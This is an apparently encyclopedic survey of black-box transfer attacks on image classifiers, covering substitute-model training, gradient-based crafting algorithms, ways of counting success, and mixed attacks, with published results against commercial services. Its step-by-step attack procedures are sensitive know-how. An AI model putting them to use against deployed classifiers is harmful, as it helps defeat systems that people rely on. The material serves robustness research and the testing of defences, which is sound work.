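# Black-box transfer attacks on neural classifiers: substitute models, targeted and untargeted success, and mixed attacks

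## What is a transfer attack, and what counts as success?

A transfer attack is a way of fooling a machine-learning model whose internals the attacker cannot see. The attacker finds a small change to an input that makes a model under their own control err, then submits the altered input to the hidden model in the hope that it errs too, which it often does. Researchers have studied this effect since 2013, mostly on neural networks that classify photographs or handwritten digits. They treat it both as a threat to deployed systems and as a test of defences. Similar published success rates can measure different things, so comparing them requires knowing how each study defined success.

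### Classifiers, small changes and access

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of pixel values, *x*, and returns a list of scores, one per class. In the notation of *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the network first computes raw scores called logits, the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss function, *J(x, y)*, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class *y*. An attacker instead changes the pixels to raise the loss, with the weights held fixed.

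An adversarial example is an input *x′* that is close to a correctly classified input *x* but that the classifier labels wrongly. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attack may make, measured in a stated norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is the Euclidean distance, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 is the number of pixels changed. A common setting, used in the benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, is an L∞ budget of 16/255, which allows every pixel to change at once by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps. Carlini and Wagner caution that no such norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

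Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute the gradients, which show the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. A black-box attacker lacks all of these. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) further divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker can probe the model with inputs and observe its outputs. An attacker who can probe the model may use the returned scores or labels to search for adversarial examples directly. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes white-box gradients on their own model.

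That model is the *substitute* and the hidden one is the *victim*, as in the abstract of *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). The attacker may train the substitute on the victim's training data, on labels obtained by querying the victim, or on both. Many papers call the victim the "target model", but "target" is also the usual word for the wrong label an attacker wants to produce. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses both "target model" and "target class", and Wang and colleagues define the victim as the "unknown target model" while also speaking of target labels. "Success on the target" could then refer to either the model or the label. Below, "target" refers only to classes. The *target class* is the specific wrong label the attacker wants, and the classifier under attack is always the *victim model*.

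### The first observation of transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that these examples carry over between networks. They searched for the smallest L2 change to an image that made a network give it a chosen wrong label, then tested the altered images on networks not used in the search.

Most of the measurements come from small networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Examples made for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units caused an error rate of 6.6% in a network with two hidden layers of 200 units. Examples made for the larger network caused an error rate of 20.3% in the smaller one. Neither network made errors on the unaltered images or on images with random noise larger than the adversarial changes.

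The two networks had seen the same training data, however, so the team split MNIST's 60,000 training images into disjoint halves and trained networks on each. Examples made for a network from one half caused 5.9% errors in an identically built network from the other half. This effect is weak, since the second network already mislabelled 2.1% of unaltered test images. When the team enlarged the same changes by an average of 40%, the error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for random noise of equal size. A search for the smallest sufficient change stops just past the decision boundary of the network it was run on, and a second network with a slightly different boundary may still classify the image correctly, which would explain why the enlargement helped so much. The experiment ruled out the possibility that adversarial examples are accidents of one training run. According to the 2018 competition report,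 the share that transfers ranges from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the dataset.

### The standard attacks

Four algorithms that work within a fixed budget are common in the literature. One is a one-step method, and the other three are iterative methods that build on it. All four compute their gradients on the substitute.

The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who derived it from the behaviour of linear models. If a model's score is a weighted sum of pixels with weights *w*, then adding a change η to the input shifts the score by *w*·η. With no pixel allowed to move by more than ε, the largest shift comes from moving every pixel by exactly ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. The shift then equals ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and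 *n* is the number of pixels. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a change of 0.1 per pixel, hard to notice in any one of them, moves the score by 78.4 times the average weight. For a neural network, FGSM treats the loss as if it were linear around *x*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The loss of a real network is not linear over a step that large. The *basic iterative method* (BIM, also called I-FGSM), which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. With step size *s* and step number *k*:

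$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + s\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\big)\big\}$$

The Clip operation pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or has left the valid brightness range. The original version of the attack moves each pixel by one brightness level per step, for 20 steps at ε = 16. Other versions set the step size to ε divided by the number of steps, so the total change to a pixel can never exceed ε.

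*Projected gradient descent* (PGD), as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it, applies the same step but starts from a random point inside the budget:

$$x_0 = x + u, \quad u \text{ random with } \|u\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The competition report calls the name PGD somewhat confusing, because BIM also follows gradients and projects back into the budget, and the two differ only in their starting point. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds that PGD needs the clipping because its start is random and its step size is unrestricted. The random start lets the attacker try again from a different point. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence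 that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

The *momentum iterative method* (MIM, or MI-FGSM) is the one designed with transfer in mind. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, argued that BIM climbs greedily into poor local maxima peculiar to the substitute. Their method keeps a running sum *g* of past gradients, starting from zero, and steps along its sign:

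$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + s\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

The decay factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to retain, and μ = 0 gives BIM. Dividing each new gradient by its L1 norm keeps a single large gradient from dominating the sum. With two ImageNet classifiers, Inception v3 as the substitute and Inception v4 as the victim, BIM and MIM both fooled the substitute on 100% of images, and FGSM fooled it on 72.3%. On the victim, MIM succeeded on 48.8% of images, FGSM on 28.2% and BIM on 22.8%.

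All of these rules are untargeted as written: they push the loss for the correct class up and do not care where the label lands. To aim at a target class *t*, the attacker replaces *y* with *t* and the plus sign with a minus. The targeted form of FGSM is

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, t)\big)$$

The step subtracts because *J(x, t)* is the negative log-probability of class *t*, so reducing this loss makes *t* more probable. In MIM, the running sum collects gradients of *J(x, t)*, and the step is again a subtraction.

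The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) looks for the smallest change that achieves a given misclassification, whereas FGSM and its relatives increase the classifier's loss as much as they can within a fixed budget. C&W minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that vanishes once the target class has the highest logit. It searches for the lowest penalty weight that still produces a success. A further setting, κ, requires the target class to lead by a margin, so that the example lies some way beyond the decision boundary. The elastic-net attack in *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) adds an L1 term to C&W's L2 term, which leaves pixels unchanged unless changing them reduces the penalty enough to offset the added distortion. Without the L1 term, EAD reduces to C&W. Chen and colleagues list κ as the "attack transferability parameter".

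Dong and colleagues point out that attacks like C&W do not guarantee that the result stays within a set L∞ or L2 limit. Anyone who compares C&W with PGD at a fixed ε has to decide how to handle examples that exceed ε, and the reported success rate depends on that decision.

### Success, and out of how many

Write *S(x)* for the substitute's label on input *x* and *V(x)* for the victim's. Take an input with true label *y* and an altered version *x′* within the budget. An untargeted attack succeeds if

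$$V(x') \ne y$$

and a targeted attack succeeds if

$$V(x') = t, \qquad t \ne y.$$

Every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but most untargeted successes miss any particular target class. Researchers can score the same altered images by either rule. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports both rates for a targeted version of MIM with random target classes. The images were crafted on one ImageNet network (DenseNet-121) and tested on another (VGG-19), which mislabelled 48.6% of them and gave the target class for 1.4%.

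A targeted rate also depends on how *t* is chosen. Carlini and Wagner distinguish between targeting a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. Kurakin et al., who introduced BIM, targeted the class the network rated least likely, because an untargeted success on ImageNet's 1,000 classes may only mean that the network confused two breeds of sled dog.

The success rate also depends on which images are counted in the denominator. As a made-up example, suppose an attacker runs a targeted attack on 1,000 images. Before the attack, the substitute and the victim both label the same 800 images correctly and mislabel the other 200. After the attack, both still mislabel those 200. Of the 800 they had labeled correctly, the substitute now mislabels 400, including 320 that it assigns to the target class.

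| Inputs in the denominator | Victim gives any wrong label | Victim gives the target class |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 440 of 1,000 = 44% | 44 of 1,000 = 4.4% |
| Inputs the victim classified correctly before the attack | 240 of 800 = 30% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
| Only examples that already fooled the substitute | 200 of 400 = 50% | 32 of 320 = 10% |

Counting over all inputs includes 200 mistakes the victim was already making as successes, which raises the untargeted rate from 30% to 44%. The targeted rate falls slightly, because an ordinary mistake is seldom the target class. The gap between untargeted and targeted transfer is therefore wider over all inputs than over correctly classified ones, even though the attack is the same.

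The bottom row holds what Inkawhich and colleagues call the untargeted and targeted transfer rates. Each has its own denominator: images that drew any wrong label from the substitute for the untargeted rate, and images that drew the target class for the targeted one. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) writes the untargeted version as a conditional probability, here in the notation above:

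$$P\big[V(x') \ne y \;\big|\; S(x) = V(x) = y,\; S(x') \ne y\big]$$

The targeted version replaces the two inequalities involving *x′* with *V(x′) = t* and *S(x′) = t*. The paper uses this form because a joint probability would also depend on the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack on the substitute. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) instead defines success jointly, as the share of all inputs on which both models err. For the invented counts, that share is 40%, which is not listed in the table.

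Real data behave the same way. The ImageNet-scale study by Kurakin and colleagues reports both kinds of figure for two copies of Inception v3 that differ in their random initialisation and the order of their training examples, at ε = 16. Over examples that had fooled the substitute, FGSM transferred in 56% of cases, BIM in 46% and the iterative least-likely-class attack in 13%. Over all 1,000 altered images the victim's error rates were 52%, 51% and 32%. FGSM's ten-point lead over BIM shrinks to one point, because BIM fools the substitute more often and so puts more examples into play. The rise from 13% to 32% is mostly something else: an ordinarily trained Inception v3 in that study mislabels about 22% of clean images, and those errors probably account for much of the 32%. (Both figures for the least-likely-class attack count any wrong label, even though the attack aims at a particular one.)

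Both ways of counting are valid, and Kurakin and colleagues match each to a kind of attacker. One attacker tests every example on the substitute and sends only those that work. The other alters every available image and hopes to cause as many errors as possible. But the two counts measure different things, and a transfer rate quoted alone omits how many examples fooled the substitute, which may be few. The rate also has to be reported with the perturbation budget, ε, because the same study found that transfer rates rose with ε for every attack it tried.

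The most useful denominator for comparing victims is the number of inputs the victim classified correctly before the attack (the middle row of the table). Below, *attack success rate* (α) uses this denominator unless stated otherwise. Wang and colleagues instead divide by all the adversarial examples in the set, which gives the same rate only when the victim labelled every original image correctly. *Defence accuracy* is 1 − α for a specified attack.

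*Robust accuracy* is a stricter measure, the fraction of all test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change the budget allows. Any finite set of attacks gives only an upper bound on it, because the attacks may miss changes that would cause errors. The bound from transfer attacks tends to be loose. For example, the defended CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which sorts small colour images into ten classes, had 64% accuracy against transferred examples and 46% against the strongest white-box attack they ran.

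## How does an attacker build a substitute model?

An attacker needs inputs and labels to train a substitute. Some attackers have the victim's training set, which supplies both. Others have a hundred images and can query the victim, or have twenty images and no access to the victim, or have only images from an unrelated source. Researchers have built working substitutes in all of these situations, though the attacks often used perturbation budgets well above 16/255.

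### With the victim's training data

In a *pure black-box attack*, the attacker trains the substitute on the victim's original data and labels and never queries the victim. Much academic work on transfer fits this description because researchers tend to train both models on the same public dataset. Dong and colleagues did so with their two Inception networks.

The attacker may not need the same images the target was trained on. *Transferability in Machine Learning* divided 50,000 MNIST training images into five disjoint sets of 10,000 and trained one model on each. With FGSM at ε = 0.3 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1), each neural network mislabelled at least 49% of the examples made for any of the others. For logistic regression, a simpler model that computes class probabilities from weighted sums of the pixels, the rates were above 94%.

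### With label queries and a small seed set

An attacker without a large labelled dataset can get labels from the victim. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced this *oracle-based attack*, so called because the attacker treats the victim as an oracle that answers queries without revealing how it reaches its answers. (If the attacker also holds the victim's training data, the attack is a mixed one.) Their attacker sees only the label for each input, without probabilities, and proceeds as follows:

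1. Collect a small seed set *S*₀ of typical inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Query the victim for the label *V(x)* of every input in the set.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on these labels.
5. Make one new input from each existing one, add the new inputs to the set, and go back to step 3.

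Step 5 is called *Jacobian-based data augmentation*. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the substitute's class scores with respect to the pixels. The attacker takes the row for the class that the victim assigned and moves every pixel by a fixed amount λ according to the sign of its derivative. If *F*<sub>c</sub> is the substitute's score for class *c*, the set after round ρ becomes

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \big\{\, x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{V(x)}(x)\big) : x \in S_\rho \,\big\}$$

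Taken literally, the plus sign in this step raises the score of the assigned class, which moves the point away from the decision boundary. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, write the same step with the gradient of the loss, which points the other way. Each new point is then an FGSM adversarial example for the current substitute, and the points approach the boundary over several rounds.

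The victim's labels at such points help the attacker locate the victim's boundary. If a step across the substitute's boundary also changes the victim's label, the victim's boundary lies between the old point and the new one. If the victim's label stays the same, the substitute's boundary is in the wrong place, and retraining on the new point pushes it outwards. When Papernot and colleagues instead chose queries by adding Gaussian noise, the substitutes failed to learn.

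The procedure can stall. Juuti and colleagues showed on a two-dimensional toy problem that untargeted steps always move points towards the nearest other class. The new points start to overlap earlier ones unless retraining moves the substitute's boundary enough between rounds. Stepping towards a randomly chosen class instead spreads the new points out.

### The 2016 attacks on online services

Papernot and colleagues first tried the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a neural network on a user's labelled dataset and then returned labels for new inputs. They uploaded MNIST and 36 hours later could query a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but they never saw its architecture or training method. Starting from 150 MNIST test images, they trained a substitute that reached 81.20% accuracy after six rounds of augmentation. The MetaMind classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the FGSM examples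 they generated from this substitute at ε = 0.3. When they started instead from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy fell to 67.00%, but the MetaMind classifier still mislabelled 78.72% of the resulting examples.

They also attacked their own classifier for the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which contains photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. With 500 or 1,000 seed images, between 64.24% and 69.03% of adversarial examples transferred at the same ε.

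An ε of 0.3 is almost five times the 16/255 used in recent ImageNet benchmarks, and the transfer rate depends heavily on ε. Against a local MNIST victim, the team measured a rate of 22.35% at ε = 0.25 and 85.22% at ε = 0.5. Juuti and colleagues later repeated the attack on their own MNIST networks with 102,400 queries and an ε of 64/255, or about 0.25. Their FGSM examples transferred in 24.4% of untargeted cases and 8.3% of targeted ones. Better crafting algorithms raised the untargeted rate to 57.4% (BIM) and the targeted rate to 17.0% (MIM).

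Each round of augmentation doubles the dataset, so *n* seeds require *n*·2^ρ labels after ρ rounds. The follow-up work in *Transferability in Machine Learning* slows this growth with *reservoir sampling*, a way of drawing a fixed number of items from a long list so that each has the same chance of selection. The first σ rounds run as before. Each later round extends only κ randomly selected points, which brings the total to

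$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$$

With 100 seeds, σ = 3 and κ = 400, ten rounds require 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. A second refinement reverses the sign of the step λ every few rounds. This raised the share of test images on which a neural-network substitute matched a neural-network victim from 78.01% to 89.28%. Adding reservoir sampling lowered that share to 82.90%, which is still higher than with the original method.

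Neither the victim nor the substitute has to be a neural network, but the substitute's scores must have derivatives. Neural-network substitutes matched about 77% to 83% of the labels of most other model types, but only 48.62% for a decision tree, which classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests and has no smooth boundary for the substitute to follow. Support vector machines, which place boundaries as far as possible from the training points, made poor substitutes for neural networks and logistic regression, matching about 12% of their labels, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

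The team then attacked two more commercial services, Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API. Both trained classifiers automatically on uploaded data, and neither was guaranteed to use neural networks. Each produced an MNIST classifier with about 92% accuracy. The table gives the share of 10,000 FGSM examples (ε = 0.3) that each classifier mislabelled.

| Queries | Refinements | Amazon, neural-network substitute | Amazon, logistic-regression substitute | Google, neural-network substitute | Google, logistic-regression substitute |
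|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | None | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | None | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000 | Alternating step and reservoir sampling | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The two best-known figures, 96.19% for Amazon and 88.94% for Google, come from the 800-query attacks, which did not use reservoir sampling. All the rates include the roughly 8% of digits that the classifiers got wrong before any attack. Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was a logistic regression, a type that FGSM fools easily. The logistic regression substitute did clearly better than the neural network with 800 queries, but the two were about level with 6,400. The researchers could not inspect the models, but they had uploaded the training data themselves, and the task was digit recognition. The results established in 2016 that hiding a classifier's internals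 is not enough to protect it, but they are weak evidence about how often an attack would succeed against a company's own product.

### With a few images and no queries

An attacker can also build a substitute without querying the victim. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a "blind" attacker uses a small labelled sample from the same distribution as the victim's training data, with 100 training images for MNIST or 150 for GTSRB, plus 50 or 100 more for validation. On MNIST, 66% of targeted examples transferred to a neural network when the attack could use 10% of the maximum perturbation, and 78% when it could use 20%.

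Those are high rates for targeted attacks, but the attack limits only how many pixels change, not how much each one changes. Ten per cent of an MNIST digit is 78 pixels, which is enough to redraw part of a stroke. The team also sent the victim only examples that had already fooled the substitute, so the rates exclude examples that failed on the substitute. Transfer was generally lower on GTSRB, especially for targeted attacks on a classifier trained by Amazon's service, which was only 72.81% accurate before the attack.

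With even fewer images, ordinary training breaks down because the network memorises them. Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, allowed the attacker at most 20 images from two classes. Their substitute is an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They pick one image from each class as a prototype, *p*₀ and *p*₁, and train the network to output the prototype of whichever class the input belongs to:

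$$\min \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big\|\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x_i)) - p_{y_i}\big\|^2$$

The network can do this only by telling the two classes apart. To attack an image, the researchers change it so that the output moves away from the correct prototype and towards the other one. They train a new substitute for each image.

On eight ImageNet victims at ε = 0.1, the best version of this attack reduced average accuracy to 31.26%. An ordinary classifier trained on the same 20 images was almost useless as a substitute and left accuracy at 81.29%. The auto-encoder also did better than a ResNet-50 trained on the victims' full dataset of 1.2 million images, in effect a pure black-box attack, which left accuracy at 36.26%. However, the auto-encoder attack ran BIM and then a second algorithm that strengthens changes to the network's intermediate features, while the ResNet-50 attack apparently used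 BIM alone, so the comparison does not show that 20 images are as good as 1.2 million.

The team also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition system, using substitutes trained on ten face images each. At ε = 0.1, the system's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40%, close to the 14.29% achieved with a substitute trained on millions of faces. The larger dataset gave a clear advantage at ε = 0.08, where accuracy was 21.85%, compared with 33.67% for the ten-image substitutes.

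An attacker can also scrape a dataset from the web. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) describes substitutes trained on about 1,000 scraped images per class, none of which overlap with the ImageNet data used to train the victim models. The paper calls this setting "pure black-box", although a "pure" attack usually means one in which the attacker has the original training data.

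### With data from another domain, or none

An attacker who can query the victim can train a substitute on images of things the victim was not built to recognise. In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) used a CIFAR-10 classifier to label ImageNet photographs, so each photograph was assigned one of the classifier's ten classes whatever it showed. They collected 30,000 labels, used 27,000 to train five substitutes together and kept the rest for validation. They chose the first batch of photographs at random, then selected photographs on which the substitutes disagreed.

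*Data-free* methods generate their own images. In the usual design, described in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), a generator network produces inputs on which the substitute and the victim disagree, and the substitute is trained to match the victim on them. Training the generator this way requires gradients through the victim, which a black-box attacker cannot compute. The attacker can instead train several substitutes and train the generator to produce inputs on which they disagree with one another. Training can also be unstable because the generator's output keeps shifting during the attack.

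*Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) lists earlier data-free attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that used up to 30 million queries, or 600 for every image in the victim's training set. Its own attack uses images from a diffusion model, which generates them by starting with noise and removing it step by step. With 10,000 label queries, the substitute reached 78.51% accuracy, compared with the victim's 93.61%. Some earlier label-only attacks reached higher accuracy, up to 87.93%, but needed 8 million queries. The substitutes' accuracies measure how well they copy the victim, not how well adversarial examples transfer.

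In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model to generate 200,000 images per dataset from prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by a class name. They trained the substitute on these images, with the prompted class as the label. On CIFAR-10, it was 80.6% accurate before the first query to the victim. They then fine-tuned it on the victim's labels. "Data-free" here means without the victim's data, since the diffusion model was itself trained on a vast collection of images.

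With 150,000 queries and a perturbation budget of 8/255, BIM examples fooled the CIFAR-10 victim in 70.79% of untargeted attempts, compared with 55.43% for the best earlier method. The targeted rate was 70.72%, unusually close to the untargeted rate, compared with 29.76% for the earlier method. When the victim returned probabilities as well as labels, the untargeted rate rose to 98.68%. Every method had the same 150,000 queries in these transfer tests. The paper's abstract reports the 98.68% figure alongside a claim of using one-hundredth of the usual query budget, which applies only to copying the victim's accuracy.

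### Does a substitute that agrees with the victim transfer better?

*Agreement* is the share of unaltered test inputs on which the substitute and the victim give the same label. An attacker can estimate it easily, and it seems a natural guide to whether adversarial examples will transfer. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* that a substitute that closely reproduces the victim's outputs should have a similar decision boundary. This holds in the limiting case, where the two models are almost identical. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) recovered models that were equivalent to their victims up to rounding error, and 100% of adversarial examples transferred.

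The evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer better from a more accurate substitute, short of a perfect copy. Papernot and colleagues concluded that a substitute's accuracy and its transfer rate are not strongly correlated. On GTSRB, attacks from their substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than attacks from two with 71.42%. Yet across the nine MNIST substitutes they compared, accuracy and transfer rate had a correlation of about 0.88. Those nine had different architectures, and the most accurate had the same architecture as the victim, so the higher accuracy may not have caused the higher transfer rate.

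Architecture complicates the results of Jindal and colleagues as well. Their victim was a ResNet-34, and they crafted examples with PGD at 8/255 on each of the five substitutes:

| Substitute | Best agreement with the victim | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 64.31% | 59.66% |
| ResNet-34 | 75.33% | 97.64% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80.62% | 52.41% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.30% | 71.64% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 87.12% | 54.81% |

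The substitute that agreed most often with the victim was among the worst for transferring attacks, and the best one had the second-lowest agreement. Jindal and colleagues suggest that the stronger architectures learned the task well, but their decision boundaries differed from the victim's.

The experiments of Juuti and colleagues are more direct because they compare ways of generating queries from the same ten seed images per class, with the same total number of queries. On GTSRB, one method randomly shifted the colours of images, and the other changed images in iterative steps towards random classes. The substitute trained with random colours agreed with the target more often (62.5% against 47.6%), but its targeted examples transferred far less often (27.5% against 84.8%). The colour changes probably helped the substitute cope with the varied lighting of real photographs, whereas the steps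 towards other classes gave it labels near the decision boundary. On MNIST, the original method of Papernot and colleagues and the random-class method had nearly equal agreement, 95.1% and 97.9%, but targeted transfer rates of 10.6% and 39.3%.

Giving the attacker the victim's probabilities instead of only its labels had a similarly uneven effect. With 50 seed images per class on MNIST, it raised untargeted transfer from 48% to 65%. Across the experiments that used seed images alone, it raised agreement by at most three percentage points. Most ordinary images lie well inside a class, so two models can give the same label to almost all of them and still differ in which small changes would flip that label.

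A low transfer rate may also be due to the attack rather than the substitute. *Attackers Can Do Better* reports transfer rates of only 0% to 16% with DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for very small changes to the input, and suggests that the changes were too small to transfer.

Shi and colleagues found both patterns in one system. As they raised the query budget on CIFAR-10 from 10,000 to 200,000, the substitute's accuracy rose from 84.22% to 87.8% and its untargeted success rate from 68.79% to 99.32%. But during the earlier training on generated pictures, the success rate peaked within about five passes through the data and then declined while accuracy kept rising, so they advise attackers to stop that stage early. The difference may arise because the two stages use different labels. Queries provide information about the victim, while further training on prompted labels may improve the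 substitute at the task without bringing it closer to the victim's boundary.

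## What does the mixed black-box attack add, and how much does the attacker's training data matter?

An attacker may have the victim's training data and also be able to query the victim. Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, called this combination a *mixed black-box attack* and used it to test their own defence, because they wanted a harder test than other designers had used. The designers of MulDef, an earlier defence, had given their attacker 150 starting images and found that about 27% of its FGSM examples succeeded on CIFAR-10. Mahmood and colleagues gave the attacker all 50,000 training images and a choice of crafting algorithms, and the best algorithm succeeded 63% of the time.

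Members of the same group used the attack in two later papers. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) calls it the adaptive black-box attack and varies how much of the training data the attacker holds. *Besting the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) compares it with the 2016 attack of Papernot and colleagues.

### The algorithm

The attacker starts with a set of the victim's training images, *X*₀, and sees only labels, never probabilities. The attack then runs as follows:

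1. Query the victim for the label *V(x)* of every image in *X*₀, and discard the original labels.
2. Train the substitute on the images and the victim's labels.
3. Make new images from existing ones with Jacobian-based augmentation, moving each pixel by λ.
4. Query the victim for the labels of the new images, and add them to the training set.
5. Train the substitute again, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
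6. Run any white-box attack on the finished substitute, and submit the altered images to the victim.

The mixed attack changes the oracle-based attack in two ways. It uses a full training set in place of the small seed set, and it allows any crafting algorithm in step 6, where Papernot and colleagues used FGSM. A pure black-box attacker trains the substitute once, on the original labels, and then goes straight to step 6.

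Against an undefended victim, step 1 probably adds little, because a network usually returns nearly all the labels it was trained on. Most of the new information must then come from the synthetic images. Relabelling matters more when a defence changes the victim's output even on ordinary images. Some defences can reject an input as suspicious instead of labelling it. Mahmood and colleagues leave rejected images out of the substitute's training set, because a substitute with a "rejected" class could steer an untargeted attack towards that class.

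The experiments attacked two undefended victim models, a ResNet-56 with 92.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 with 93.56% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The substitute was much smaller than either, with four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers and an output layer. The attacker had all 50,000 CIFAR-10 or 60,000 Fashion-MNIST training images and ran four rounds with λ = 0.1, on a brightness scale of length 1.

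To measure success, the team altered the first 1,000 test images that the victim classified correctly. Targeted attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. The L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.05 (about 13/255). For Fashion-MNIST it was 0.15 (about 38/255) in the 2019 paper and 0.1 in the 2021 paper.

### How many labels the attack needs

The number of queries depends on how the dataset grows, and the papers give two different rules. In the 2019 pseudocode, the dataset doubles each round, as in the original attack of Papernot and colleagues. The new images from the last round come too late for training, so *N* rounds require

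$$|X_0|\cdot 2^{N-1}$$

labels, provided the attacker stores earlier labels instead of asking for them again. In the 2021 pseudocode, each round makes new images only from the most recent batch. The dataset therefore grows by the same amount every time, and *E* rounds after the first training require

$$|X_0|\,(E+1)$$

labels. With four rounds, the two rules give quite different totals:

| Growth rule | CIFAR-10 labels | Fashion-MNIST labels |
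|---|---|---|
| Doubling (2019 pseudocode) | 400,000 | 480,000 |
| One batch per round (2021 pseudocode) | 250,000 | 300,000 |

Neither total is certain. The 2019 paper elsewhere gives the augmented CIFAR-10 set's size as 2⁵ × 50,000, or 1.6 million, which would take six rounds under the doubling rule. The appendix of the 2021 paper still describes doubling. *Beware the Black-Box* states the doubling rule with four rounds, which supports the figure of 400,000.

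On any of these counts, the attack needs far more labels than the 3,600 that Papernot and colleagues needed with reservoir sampling. But the attacker collects these labels only once, and can then create each new adversarial example without querying the victim until submitting it. Attacks that search for the victim's decision boundary directly need new queries for every image. Mahmood and colleagues allowed one such attack, RayS, 10,000 queries per image, so 400,000 queries would cover only 40 images.

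### Pure and mixed attacks on undefended models

The 2019 paper reports success rates for both attacks under each of six crafting algorithms. Each cell below gives the pure attack's rate, then the mixed attack's.

| Algorithm | Fashion-MNIST, untargeted | Fashion-MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57% → 83% | 13% → 33% | 56% → 67% | 10% → 12% |
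| BIM | 64% → 89% | 11% → 50% | 55% → 62% | 8% → 14% |
| PGD | 63% → 90% | 12% → 50% | 55% → 62% | 8% → 12% |
| MIM | 65% → 90% | 18% → 57% | 62% → 72% | 15% → 19% |
| C&W | 9% → 5% | 1% → 3% | 8% → 2% | 2% → 1% |
| EAD | 10% → 7% | 1% → 2% | 8% → 2% | 2% → 1% |

MIM was the best or joint-best algorithm in every setting. On Fashion-MNIST, querying the victim raised MIM's untargeted success rate from 65% to 90% and its targeted success rate from 18% to 57%. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted rate rose by ten percentage points and the targeted rate by four.

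The 2021 paper reports similar success rates for the mixed attack with MIM: 89% untargeted and 54% targeted on Fashion-MNIST, and 74% untargeted and 22% targeted on CIFAR-10. A rate measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, and training a new substitute adds variation. The size of the targeted gain on CIFAR-10 is therefore uncertain. It was about four points in one paper and nearly eight in the other.

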